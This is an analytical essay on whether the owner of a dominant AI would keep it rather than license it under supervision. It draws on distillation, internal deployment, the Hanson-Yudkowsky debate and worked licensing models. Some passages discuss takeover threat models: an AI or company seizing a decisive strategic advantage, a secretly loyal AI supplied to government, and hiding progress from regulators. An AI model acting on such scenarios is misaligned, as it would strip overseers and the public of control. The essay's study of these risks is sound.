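# Why the owner of a dominant AI might keep it rather than license it under government supervision

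## The choice between keeping, selling and licensing a powerful AI

A dominant AI is an artificial intelligence system so far ahead of all others that no rival can match what its owner does with it. The owner is the person, company or government that decides what the system does and who else may use it. Its first owner could keep it, sell it or license it.

An owner that keeps its AI runs it for its own purposes and gives outsiders neither the model nor general access to it. It might use the AI to design drugs, trade securities or build the next AI, and sell only the results. An owner that sells access keeps the model on its own machines, or on those of its cloud partners, and charges customers for answers to their requests. Under licensed production, other firms receive the right and the means to run and distribute the AI themselves, on terms that a public authority supervises. The most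 important of these means is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

Selling or licensing a powerful AI is roughly like selling or licensing a patented drug. The drug's inventor can make and sell every pill, or license other manufacturers to make them under a medicines regulator's supervision. But an AI's owner can also benefit from keeping it, because it can work for them without any customers, whereas unsold pills earn the inventor nothing.

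| | Keeping | Selling access | Licensed production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The owner | The owner, and any cloud partners that host the model | The owner and every licensee |
| Who earns the money | The owner, from what it does with the AI | The owner, from fees; customers, from what they build on the answers | Licensees, from their customers; the owner, from royalties |
| Who can see what the AI does | The owner | The owner sees the requests; customers see the answers they get | Each licensee sees its own customers' use; the authority sees what the licence terms oblige firms to show |
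| Who can switch it off | The owner | The owner, for one customer or for all | Each licensee, for its own copies; the authority, by withdrawing licences, if it can find every copy |

No company yet holds a dominant AI in this sense. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* rated Claude Fable 5.2, the flagship model of the American developer Anthropic, as "almost" a match for most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models tried on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI met its standard for an employee. Fable 5.2's lead is also small. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark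 tests. At a setting below its maximum, it only ties with its rivals at 62, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

### Training a model and running it

During training, a very large cluster of chips processes an enormous amount of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. The chips only have to hold them in memory and calculate the answer piece by piece.

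Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), while a cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Serving millions of customers takes far more than one cluster, because each can answer only a limited number of requests at once, but a firm that wants one working copy doesn't need that capacity. The weights of the top downloadable models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

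A licensee could run the AI without the skill or money to train one, so licensing production would hand over most of what the owner's training budget had paid for. Taking the AI back would be difficult. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to preserve the option of restraining AI development, describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. He argues that even if only a limited group received the weights, it would be extremely difficult to check that nobody had copied them further. A regulator that withdrew an AI licence would have to look for a file and a small cluster of chips, which are easier to hide than a drug factory.

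### How frontier models reach users

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a scale of six levels of access to a model, from use only by the developer to full public release. The four levels in between are release in stages, use through an application that the developer hosts, use through a cloud service or an API, and models that users can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale but lists fine-tuning through an API separately, where customers can adapt the model but not download it.

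A developer often offers the same model in several ways at once. It builds the model into its own products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It also sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. These customers pay for each token, a unit of text, that they send or receive, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

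Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable 5.2 to their own cloud customers. A new model may be released in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access first for selected organisations, and later for ChatGPT subscribers and through the company's API and the clouds of Microsoft and Amazon. Some versions, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, are available only to users who pass a vetting process. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

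A cloud partner is the closest of these intermediaries to a licensed producer, since it sells the use of a model that somebody else trained. But the owner picks the partner and settles the terms with it by private contract, with no public authority involved.

Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis named GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as the leading models with published weights. The third strongest, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 42 on its index at the time, against 53 for the two leading closed models. Publishing weights lets outsiders run a model, as licensed production would, but the developer does not choose who receives the copies and cannot recall them. The companies with the most powerful models have mostly avoided publishing weights, and customers cannot download any of the eight models in TecAdmin's November list.

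### Distillation

An owner who sells access to a model keeps the weights, but customers can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A customer can do the same with somebody else's model, and so acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

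The largest public case rests on one company's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, which seems right because the evidence consists of request metadata, internet addresses and, in some instances, corroboration from other firms, and because Anthropic both sells the model and supports export controls on advanced chips.

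Outsiders can train a copy of a model on its outputs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a trade-off between usefulness and exposure. Intermediate reasoning, corrections of errors and records of how a model uses its tools all help a paying customer, but they are also good training material for a copy. Several providers therefore hide their models' full reasoning or show only a short summary. An owner that sells access can reduce its exposure this way, though the product becomes less transparent, and it can eliminate the exposure only by giving outsiders no outputs.

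### Internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past the experimental stage and performs tasks that generate value only for its developer.

The AI a company uses internally may differ from the product it sells. Customers get a model that refuses harmful requests and works through an interface with limited permissions. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let the system read confidential code, change experimental software or start training another model. Outsiders see little of this because internal use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage, analysis by researchers and scrutiny from competitors that follow a public release. A regulator learns only what the company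 chooses to disclose or what the law requires it to report.

Developers commonly use a model internally and also sell it. OpenAI has done both with GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing the system card, the company's document on the model's tests and safeguards. A developer that keeps a model uses it internally without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, forecast that a growing number of the most advanced systems would be kept this way, possibly for their whole working life. The report acknowledged that the public knows little about internal use. It is therefore also uncertain who is ahead today, since a ranking of released models cannot include one that its developer has held back.

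### Who the owner might be

The owner of a dominant AI would probably be a company, because companies train the leading models, but it may be a smaller group within the company. A system that runs only on internal servers is controlled by whoever sets the permissions, and Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right access could redirect it towards harmful goals. A few executives or engineers could in principle use a dominant AI without the knowledge of their board or shareholders. That group would then be the owner in practice, whoever held legal title to the weights.

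A state could also own a dominant AI, either by building one or by taking over a company that has built one. Stix and colleagues mention that AI companies may merge with future government projects or undergo a "soft" nationalisation, in which the state gains control without a formal takeover. They add that many of the concerns about internal deployment would stay the same. But state ownership would remove the outside supervisor from the choice between keeping, selling and licensing, because a government that owned the AI would answer only to its own legislature and courts, or to other states with enough leverage to insist on terms.

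### What supervision can mean

Licensed production includes a supervisor by definition, but a government might also try to supervise an owner that sells access or keeps its AI to itself. Barnett lists several ways to get information, including mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, protection for whistleblowers, third-party audits, interviews with staff, and resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at nuclear facilities. The government could use these measures to learn what the owner is doing, but they would not by themselves change the owner's behavior.

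A licence to operate, which the authority can refuse or withdraw, goes further, as does a requirement to pass tests before release. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for the most capable systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict the degree of deployment. None of these powers would oblige a developer to let anyone else use what it had built. Pre-release testing is also weak against an owner that plans no release, and Kwon and Casper find that present AI rules impose obligations mainly when a system leaves the company.

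Governments can also regulate price and access, as they do for electricity networks. A price rule caps what the owner may charge. An access rule requires the owner to serve customers on equal terms or, in the strongest version, to give other firms the model's weights so that they can provide the service themselves. A price cap has no effect on an owner that sells nothing. An order to hand over the weights would still apply to that owner, at least in principle, but the authority must know that the model exists, obtain a complete copy and find people able to run it. It may depend on the owner's cooperation for each of these.

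A government could take over this decision by buying the developer, nationalising it or taking a controlling share. It could then direct the use of the AI as any other owner would, but it would still have to choose whether to keep the system, sell access to it or license others to produce it.

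## The argument that an owner would keep it

The argument that the owner of a dominant AI would keep it rests on five premises:

1. The owner's lead is large and lasts.
2. The owner can gain more by using the AI than customers would pay for it.
3. Selling or licensing the AI leaks the lead to others.
4. Government supervision costs the owner more than it gives in return.
5. Nobody can make the owner share.

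An owner that wants only profit will prefer to keep its AI only if premises 1 to 4 are true, and will be able to keep it only if premise 5 is true. Premise 2 isn't enough by itself, because an owner can both use its AI and sell access to it. Turning customers away pays only if serving them reduces what the owner earns from its own use. That could happen if customers copy the AI, compete with the owner in the same markets, or take up chips that the owner needs.

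If the owner wants power, the argument doesn't need premise 2, because the owner would give up licensing fees to stay ahead. The argument still requires that the owner have a lead and that access would strengthen people who might resist the owner. Premise 4 follows almost automatically, because any effective supervisor limits the owner's power. An owner that cares mainly about safety may keep the AI because it expects others to misuse it or race ahead carelessly. The argument doesn't need premise 2 in this case either, but whether the owner accepts premise 4 depends on how much it trusts the supervisor.

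### Premise 1: the lead is large and lasts

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described an extreme case of a company keeping its technology to itself. He asked his blog readers to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools for making better tools. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea with him over the following weeks, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange.

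Hanson doubted that such a plan could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use its tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If so, an owner that keeps its AI slows its own progress by cutting itself off from that community.

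Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how smoothly the technology progresses. If progress is smooth, nobody dominates, even if nobody shares. If it is somewhat steep, a project that hoards its advances pulls ahead through compound growth, whereas sharing would keep competitors close together. If progress has cliffs, a single discovery can give one project the option of taking over the world, however much everyone had shared until then. He expected AI to have cliffs, and he expected a project's improvements to stay with it because it would be hard to transfer what one AI system had learned to another of a different design. Hanson replied that anyone who expects AI to favour a single winner far more than any earlier technology did needs a very good additional argument, and that he had not yet heard one.

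Later evidence favours Hanson on the exchange of abilities. A developer can now distil abilities from somebody else's model into its own, and the leading companies train similar systems on similar chips and data. If they all automate their research, they may converge on equally good methods, and competition would push the price of AI down towards the cost of running it.

Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2026, accepts that the top companies are within a few months of each other, but argues that one of them could still pull far ahead. Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in months becomes a much larger gap in capability. If automated researchers make progress ten times as fast as people do, a company that gets them three months before its rival will make 30 months of progress at the old pace before the rival gets them. Cotra sees "a good chance" that a company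 with such a lead would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's, though she adds that much depends on how fast research accelerates.

Her mechanism makes the lead large but doesn't by itself make it last, because the rival gets the same acceleration three months later. An owner that wants power may need only a short period in which nobody can resist it, but a pharmaceutical business needs the lead to last for years because it has to run clinical trials.

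The size of the owner also matters. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether one AI project could come to rule the world. Christiano argued that a small group with a technological advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the advantage is large enough to make up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Leading developers now spend far more than $1 billion. A team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to produce as much.

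### Premise 2: using the AI earns more than selling it

The 2023 forum post *More money with less risk* compares the price of a model's work with that of human work. A fast American programmer costs about $2 per line of working code, while OpenAI charged about $0.00002 for a line from its model GPT-3.5. The post concludes that anyone with a "build-anything machine" would be foolish to rent it out cheaply and should instead use it and sell what it builds, for example by selling a drug but keeping the AI that designed it.

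The comparison exaggerates the gain. The programmer's $2 also pays for working out what the client wants and for fixing mistakes, and by the post's own account the model's code was less reliable. If an AI matched programmers in these respects, an exclusive owner could undercut them and still charge far more than the price of the tokens. If several companies had such an AI, they would soon undercut each other too.

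*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, predicts that AI companies will start businesses of their own and run them on models they don't release. It argues that the companies can't easily cut costs, because they would fall behind in research, and can't raise prices much, because developers of open models catch up within 6 to 12 months. It also argues that investors will finance their losses for only about one more funding round. The essay's main example of a business they could enter is financial trading, where the largest firms earn as much as $50 billion a year in net trading revenue and the whole industry earns about $200 billion.

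Trading is a good example for the argument because sharing a profitable method destroys part of its value. Suppose that bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and traders can move $100 million a year through the gap. If only one trader knows this, that trader earns $1 million. If a second trader joins and their competition narrows the gap to 0.5%, they earn a total of $500,000, or $250,000 each. The first trader would therefore lose $750,000 of profit by selling the method, but the buyer could afford to pay at most $250,000 for it. The essay generalises this into a rule that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it.

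Most markets don't follow that rule. If two companies use the same AI to find drugs for different diseases, neither makes the other's drug less valuable. The essay's evidence that companies are already moving in this direction is also thin. It includes a rumour that the start-up SSI trades internally, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could plausibly help with drug discovery, according to the essay.

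Specialisation is a reason to sell access to the AI even when the owner could do its customers' work. Shopping centre owners could run the shops themselves, but they rent out most of their units because shopkeepers know their trade better and much of the profit comes back as rent. An AI's owner could likewise leave insurance to insurers and charge them for the AI. The comparison weakens as the AI improves, because the owner could run thousands of copies of a system that knows the trade, which a landlord can't do with an experienced shopkeeper. The owner still couldn't copy factories, patients for clinical trials or operating licences, so firms with access to these would have something to bargain with.

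Chips limit how much an owner can do alone. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that if AI can do most jobs, the amount of inference a party can run becomes a main determinant of its economic power, as labour is today. An owner with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between its own businesses and its customers. It would probably start with its most profitable internal uses, and sell capacity once another copy of the AI working internally, for example on a trading desk, would earn less than a customer would pay to use the same chips.

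Licensees would bring their own chips. Christiano similarly argues that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because its usefulness is proportional to the scale at which people can deploy it. The owner could instead rent more chips, if their holders agreed. Licensed production is therefore most attractive to an owner that has few chips when others have many and won't rent them out.

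### Narrow leads and long leads

In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (2026), Alex Kantrowitz argues that a company with a narrow lead in AI may do best to withhold its strongest model and build products that competitors can't match with the previous generation. He places OpenAI and Anthropic in this position, with perhaps five to seven companies near the top. If one or two companies have a long lead, he argues, they should sell their models at a high markup, and if several are tied, they should sell products built on the models. This is nearly the opposite of the usual version of the argument, in which an owner keeps its AI to itself when it is far ahead.

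A longer lead raises the price an owner can charge. Suppose a firm earns $100 from a task with the leader's model and $90 with a rival's model that is almost free. The leader can charge at most $10. If the firm earned only $20 with the rival's model, the leader could charge up to $80.

However, a narrow lead also limits what the leader can earn from its own products, because a competitor can build nearly the same product using a rival's model. Withholding the model makes sense only if customers stay with the product after rivals have caught up, for example because switching is expensive. Kantrowitz gives some reason to expect this. Established software companies have ageing products and rigid organisations, so a newcomer with a better product might take their customers before they respond. But he also says that withholding the best models would probably destroy OpenAI's and Anthropic's API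 revenue, just as they prepare to go public.

Competition might in theory stop several equal companies from selling at all. Suppose opening a service costs $10 million, a sole seller would earn $100 million, and two or more sellers would compete the price down to the cost of running the model. If every company sold, none would recover the $10 million, so each would prefer that nobody sold. Their restraint would be fragile, because any of them could gain by selling first, and many customers stay with the first seller.

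If an owner has a long lead, its choice between selling access to the AI and taking over its customers' businesses depends on which would lose it more money. Selling loses money because the owner can't tell how much each customer would pay, so it charges many of them too little. Taking over loses money wherever the owner runs a business less well than the customer did. This second loss shrinks as the AI takes over more of the customers' work. In formal models of licensing, too, an inventor far enough ahead can do without licensees. Kantrowitz's rule fits a company that is far ahead in models but still depends on other firms to turn them into products, whereas the usual claim fits an AI that can also do those firms' work, which is closer to a dominant AI.

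### Premise 3: selling leaks the lead

There are other leaks besides distillation and copied weights. *More money with less risk* adds that a successful service attracts imitators, who use public discussions to piece together how the model works, and hackers, who may not target a model they haven't heard of. An owner that sells only drugs or finished software reveals much less about its model.

Leaks take time to do damage, though. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that copying an idea takes effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly even after publishing it. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a better extraction technique profits from its own ore even if every other mining company copies the technique. An AI's owner that also held a large share of the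 world's chips could likewise still profit despite some leaks.

Leaks do more harm to an owner that wants time for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer whose rivals are one month behind can't do that work without losing its lead. It would also lose its lead if it used a safe version of the AI that ran a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. This is a serious reason to keep an AI that doesn't depend on profit. But Bostrom also observes that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, so the secrecy that gives an owner time for safety work also makes it easier for the owner to monopolise those benefits.

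An owner can reduce leaks without leaving the market. It could sell an older or weaker model at a high markup and use the newest one only for its own research and planning. Customers would then be copying a system the owner had already surpassed. The owner would keep its dominant AI and have outside income, so it wouldn't need internal businesses to pay its bills.

Keeping the AI doesn't protect it from theft. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated those companies already and could take whatever it really wanted. If his second-hand account is accurate, an owner that refuses to license its AI gives up the fees and may still lose its lead to China.

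There is also a tension between premises 1 and 3. If others can easily copy an AI, the lead is unlikely to last even if the owner sells nothing. If nobody can copy it, the owner can sell access without losing the lead. Premise 3 therefore matters most when an AI is easy to copy with access to it but hard to reproduce without that access. Distillation suggests that present models are partly like this.

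### Premise 4: supervision costs more than it gives

Under supervision, inspectors may leak what they learn about the AI, and the authority may delay or forbid its most profitable uses. Letting others use the AI also exposes the owner to claims for damage. *More money with less risk* warns that the seller of a machine that builds whatever customers ask for would probably face unlimited liability for the harm it does. An owner that sells only finished products avoids responsibility for its customers' projects, though it remains liable for its own.

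In return, a public authority can enforce agreements that competitors don't trust each other to keep. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky project would leave the competitors less unequal. A company that might lose the race has reason to want such an agreement as insurance, but one that is certain of its lead would only be giving money away. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible once premise 1 is true, and a government that wants an owner to accept supervision would do better to ask before anyone knows who will win.

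Some owners might share their AI even against their own interest. Big Technology reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, asked about keeping the best models from the public, said "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and called the concentration of power with AI terrifying. But OpenAI makes its money by selling AI, so Altman gave up little by saying this, and his statement doesn't bind whoever runs OpenAI when a dominant AI exists.

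An owner that regards its rivals as reckless could also keep its AI for unselfish reasons. Yudkowsky argued that competitors share more when they have the same values, so Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values are to cooperate. He preferred a future with one highest authority, or at least some stable worldwide rules, to one in which many powerful parties spend their resources defending themselves.

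Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technology and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. An owner could have the advantage and choose not to form a singleton. According to Katja Grace's summary of his book, Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI acting for itself would be more likely than a human group to form one. His reasons include that people avoid large risks and are constrained by moral rules. As an example of avoiding risk, a reader commenting on the summary suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed.

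Yudkowsky's calculation for an AI includes no such restraints. He assigned 10 units of value to sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 to taking over the universe, and concluded that an AI indifferent to people would take over. He chose these numbers only to illustrate the point. The difference in value could be much smaller for human owners, since most of them already live well and have a great deal to lose. That would make them less likely to attempt world conquest, but an owner too cautious to attempt it might still keep its AI to get rich or stay safe.

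### Premise 5: nobody can make the owner share

Planned Obsolescence gives the most detailed recent account of how a company could escape government control. Cotra expects police, auditors and armies to depend increasingly on AI for protection from other people's AI. She writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." This would happen if one company's system were so much better than all others that institutions could defend themselves against it only by using it.

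Cotra then describes two ways the company could gain power. It could supply the government with an AI that is secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, or it could keep its best AI internal and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. The first involves selling the AI, so an owner that wants power doesn't always have a reason to keep it. The owner might gain more control by making everyone depend on its AI. Cotra would therefore require companies to sell whatever models they use internally and to train them to obey the law rather than the company.

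The main objection to premise 5 is that a government would act before the company became too strong. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, strongly expected that any American or Chinese president who understood such a lead would nationalise a private company that had it. Christiano likewise thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking other people's without serious repercussions. An AI company has offices, staff and data centres in some country and depends on that country's courts to protect its property.

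Shulman's prediction assumes that the president understands what the company has. Bostrom's book treats this as uncertain. A government that expects rapid progress may want to monitor or take over the leading projects, and large projects are easy to find. But officials may fail to recognise the danger, and a small project that was secret from the start would be hard to trace. Frontier training now takes so many chips that a government could hardly overlook the data centre, though it could overlook a model that ran there and that nobody outside had used.

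A company that fears nationalisation might offer licensed production under government supervision, because royalties are better than losing everything. It might instead conceal its progress until seizure was no longer possible. Concealment is more tempting if the company expects its position to improve quickly, as it would during the acceleration that Cotra describes. If its lead grows more slowly, officials have more time to notice, and a settlement becomes more attractive.

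### When the owner is a state

If the government seized the AI, the AI would have a new owner, but who else may use it would remain undecided. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. The danger of human takeover applies to officials as much as to company executives.

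A company benefits from other firms' use of its AI only through the fees they pay, whereas a state can also tax those firms' profits and their workers' wages. This makes premise 2 weaker for a state, at least within its own borders, and gives the state some reason to let domestic firms produce the AI under licence. If the state merged all domestic developers into one project, it would remove the competition that now pushes each of them to sell, but the project could still charge customers monopoly prices.

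In dealings with other countries, premise 3 matters more than money. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* claims that superintelligence will give its holder a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival is at stake in the contest with China. A government that believes this would withhold the AI from rival states almost regardless of how much they offered to pay. Christiano accepts that in wartime the harm from strengthening an enemy can outweigh the gains from selling a technology. Even then, he expects states to form coalitions and share technology within them, until at most a handful of competing factions remain. Allies could therefore still get access to an AI that is withheld from rivals.

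Premise 4 means little when the owner is also the supervisor. Premise 5 now concerns other states, which can't nationalise the AI but can threaten war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If the technology would give one state a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race makes war between great powers more likely. They add that a race raises the risk of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

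Hanson's 2008 warning applies more directly to states than to companies. He argued that a total war over technology exists once any substantial group believes it does, because the others must then act as if it were true. He also thought governments overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead. A state could therefore keep its AI because it expected its rivals to keep theirs, even if its lead was too small or too brief to justify doing so.

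## Economic models of when an owner licenses

Economists have studied the choice between keeping and licensing an invention since the 1960s, mostly with patents in mind. In a typical model, a firm has found a cheaper way to make something its competitors also make, and it can use the method alone or license it to them. An AI that does work companies now pay people to do is an invention of this kind, so the models give some idea of how far ahead an owner must be before it prefers to keep its AI, and of what might persuade it to license anyway.

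### Why information is hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information, which can be expensive to discover but is usually cheap to pass on. He argued that without legal protection, an owner can't simply sell information on the open market, because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the monopoly. The owner can keep an effective monopoly, he concluded, only by being the one who uses the information. But he added that this may not help the owner much, since others may be able to exploit the information better.

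Even an owner that keeps its information to itself reveals some of it. Arrow noted that any productive use exposes the information at least in part, and that employees take it with them when they change firms. This applies more to the methods for training an AI than to its weights, because an engineer can remember a training method but not a terabyte of numbers.

Arrow also described a paradox in the demand for information. A buyer doesn't know what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Selling access to an AI largely avoids this problem, because a customer can try the model for a few dollars without getting the weights. The paradox still applies to training methods, which a buyer can't test without learning them.

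Information used for further research is especially hard to charge for. Arrow's example is the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. Another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery and should in principle pay for it, as should anyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds, but no workable patent law could track all these uses. The owner of an AI that does research would have the same difficulty with its licensees. If a licensee used the AI to find a catalyst, and then used the catalyst to develop a plastic, the owner could hardly calculate its share of the plastic's value. It would not need to calculate a share if it did the research itself. This reason for keeping an AI is stronger when the AI makes discoveries than when it answers customers' emails.

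### A small improvement and a drastic one

A simple example shows how the size of the improvement affects the owner's choice. Two firms make an identical product, and its price is 100 minus their total output. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what the other produces. Each firm's only cost is 60 per unit. The courts enforce every contract, and the technology does not leak.

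Under these assumptions, a firm with unit cost *a* whose rival has unit cost *b* produces (100 − 2*a* + *b*)/3 units, as long as both firms sell something. Its profit is the square of its output. At first, each firm sells about 13 units and makes a profit of about 178.

Now one firm acquires an AI that cuts its unit cost from 60 to 50. If the firm keeps the AI to itself, it sells 20 units and its rival sells 10. The price is 70, so the owner earns 400 and the rival 100.

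The owner could instead license the AI for a fixed fee. Both firms would then produce at a cost of 50 and earn about 278 each from their sales. The rival would earn 100 without the licence, so it would pay up to 178 for it. The owner would earn up to 456 from its sales and the fee, more than it earns by keeping the AI to itself.

A royalty of 10 per unit is better still for the owner. The rival's cost is then 50 plus the royalty, or 60, the same as before, so neither firm changes its output and the price stays at 70. The owner still earns 400 from its own sales and collects another 100 in royalties, for a total of 500.

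If the AI instead cuts the unit cost to 10, a firm without competitors would charge 55, which is below the rival's unit cost of 60. The rival has to leave the market, and the owner sells 45 units at a profit of 45 each, earning 2,025. Economists call a cost reduction drastic if the monopoly price under the new method is below the unit cost of the old one, a distinction Arrow introduced. In this example, any reduction to a unit cost below 20 is drastic.

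If the owner licensed the drastic improvement for a fixed fee, each firm would sell 30 units at a price of 40 and earn 900. Even if the rival handed over its entire profit, the owner would have only 1,800, less than the 2,025 it earns by keeping the AI to itself. Any royalty low enough for the rival to sell something also leaves the owner with less than 2,025, so the owner keeps the AI. Licensing made sense for the small improvement because the rival was going to compete anyway and the licence let the owner share in the savings, but licensing the drastic one would bring back a competitor that had already left the market.

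Customers would prefer the licence. They pay 55 if the owner keeps the drastic improvement and 40 if both firms have it.

### Fees and royalties

An owner that can charge only a fixed fee may keep an improvement that is well short of drastic. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, studied two competing firms under this restriction and found that they would not license major innovations, whereas equally efficient firms would tend to license minor ones. In the example above, the owner earns more by keeping the AI than by licensing it for a fixed fee once the new cost is below about 33. At a cost of 30, it earns 1,111 by keeping the AI, 1,078 with a fixed fee and 1,211 with a royalty of 30 per unit.

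A royalty makes licensing attractive in more cases than a fixed fee does, but it is charged per unit, so someone has to count the units. An owner that sells access to its AI can do this easily, but when licensees run the AI themselves, they keep their own records. If the owner can't check those records, it may have to charge a fixed fee, which makes it more likely to keep the AI. A public authority that audited licensees' use could make royalties practical again.

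Katz and Shapiro also found that if at least one of the two firms would refuse to license an innovation, a firm that would refuse ends up with it. Similarly, if AI developers bid for a start-up with an important new method, the developer that planned to exclude the others might offer the most. The owner of a dominant AI might therefore be less willing to share it than the average developer.

The results change if the inventor doesn't make the product. Kamien and Tauman (1986) found in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* that such an inventor earns more from fixed fees than from royalties, and that customers are also better off with fees. If the owner of the small improvement had no factory, it could charge each firm a fee of about 178, for a total of 356, while a royalty of 10 per unit would bring in 267. Ma, Sen and Tauman (2024) found in *Optimal patent licensing*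 that for relatively significant innovations, an outside inventor can do best by combining an upfront fee with a royalty.

In Kamien and Tauman's model, an inventor licenses to a single producer only if the innovation is drastic. In the example, two firms bidding for the exclusive right to produce at a cost of 10 would offer up to 2,025, while selling licences to both would raise at most 1,800. An AI company that doesn't want to run other businesses might therefore still create a monopoly in each industry by licensing its AI exclusively to one firm there.

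But an owner doesn't need exclusivity if it can collect a royalty from many small producers. Arrow showed that an inventor can earn the full monopoly profit this way. With a cost of 10 and a royalty of 45 per unit, competing producers would charge 55 and sell 45 units between them, and the owner would collect 2,025, the same as it would earn by keeping the AI. The choice would then depend on things the calculation leaves out. Licensing is better if the producers know their customers better than the owner does, but worse if they hide sales or copy the AI.

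All these results are for firms selling identical products. Erkal (2004), in *Optimal Licensing Policy in Differentiated Industries*, studied firms whose products differ and found that the owner would not license a small enough innovation if the products were similar enough. The rule "license small improvements and keep drastic ones" therefore does not always hold.

### When the owner can't supply the whole market

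So far the owner has been able to produce as much as it likes. Suppose instead that each firm can make at most 20 units, and that the AI again cuts the cost to 10. If the owner keeps the AI, it sells 20 units and the rival still sells 10 at the old cost. The price is 70, and the owner earns 1,200. If it licenses the AI, both firms sell 20 units at a price of 60 and earn 1,000 each before the licence fee. The rival would have earned 100 without the licence, so it pays up to 900. The owner can therefore earn up to 1,900 by licensing, so it licenses even though the improvement is drastic.

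| New unit cost | Keeping | Best fixed fee | Best royalty | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 456 | 500 | License for a royalty |
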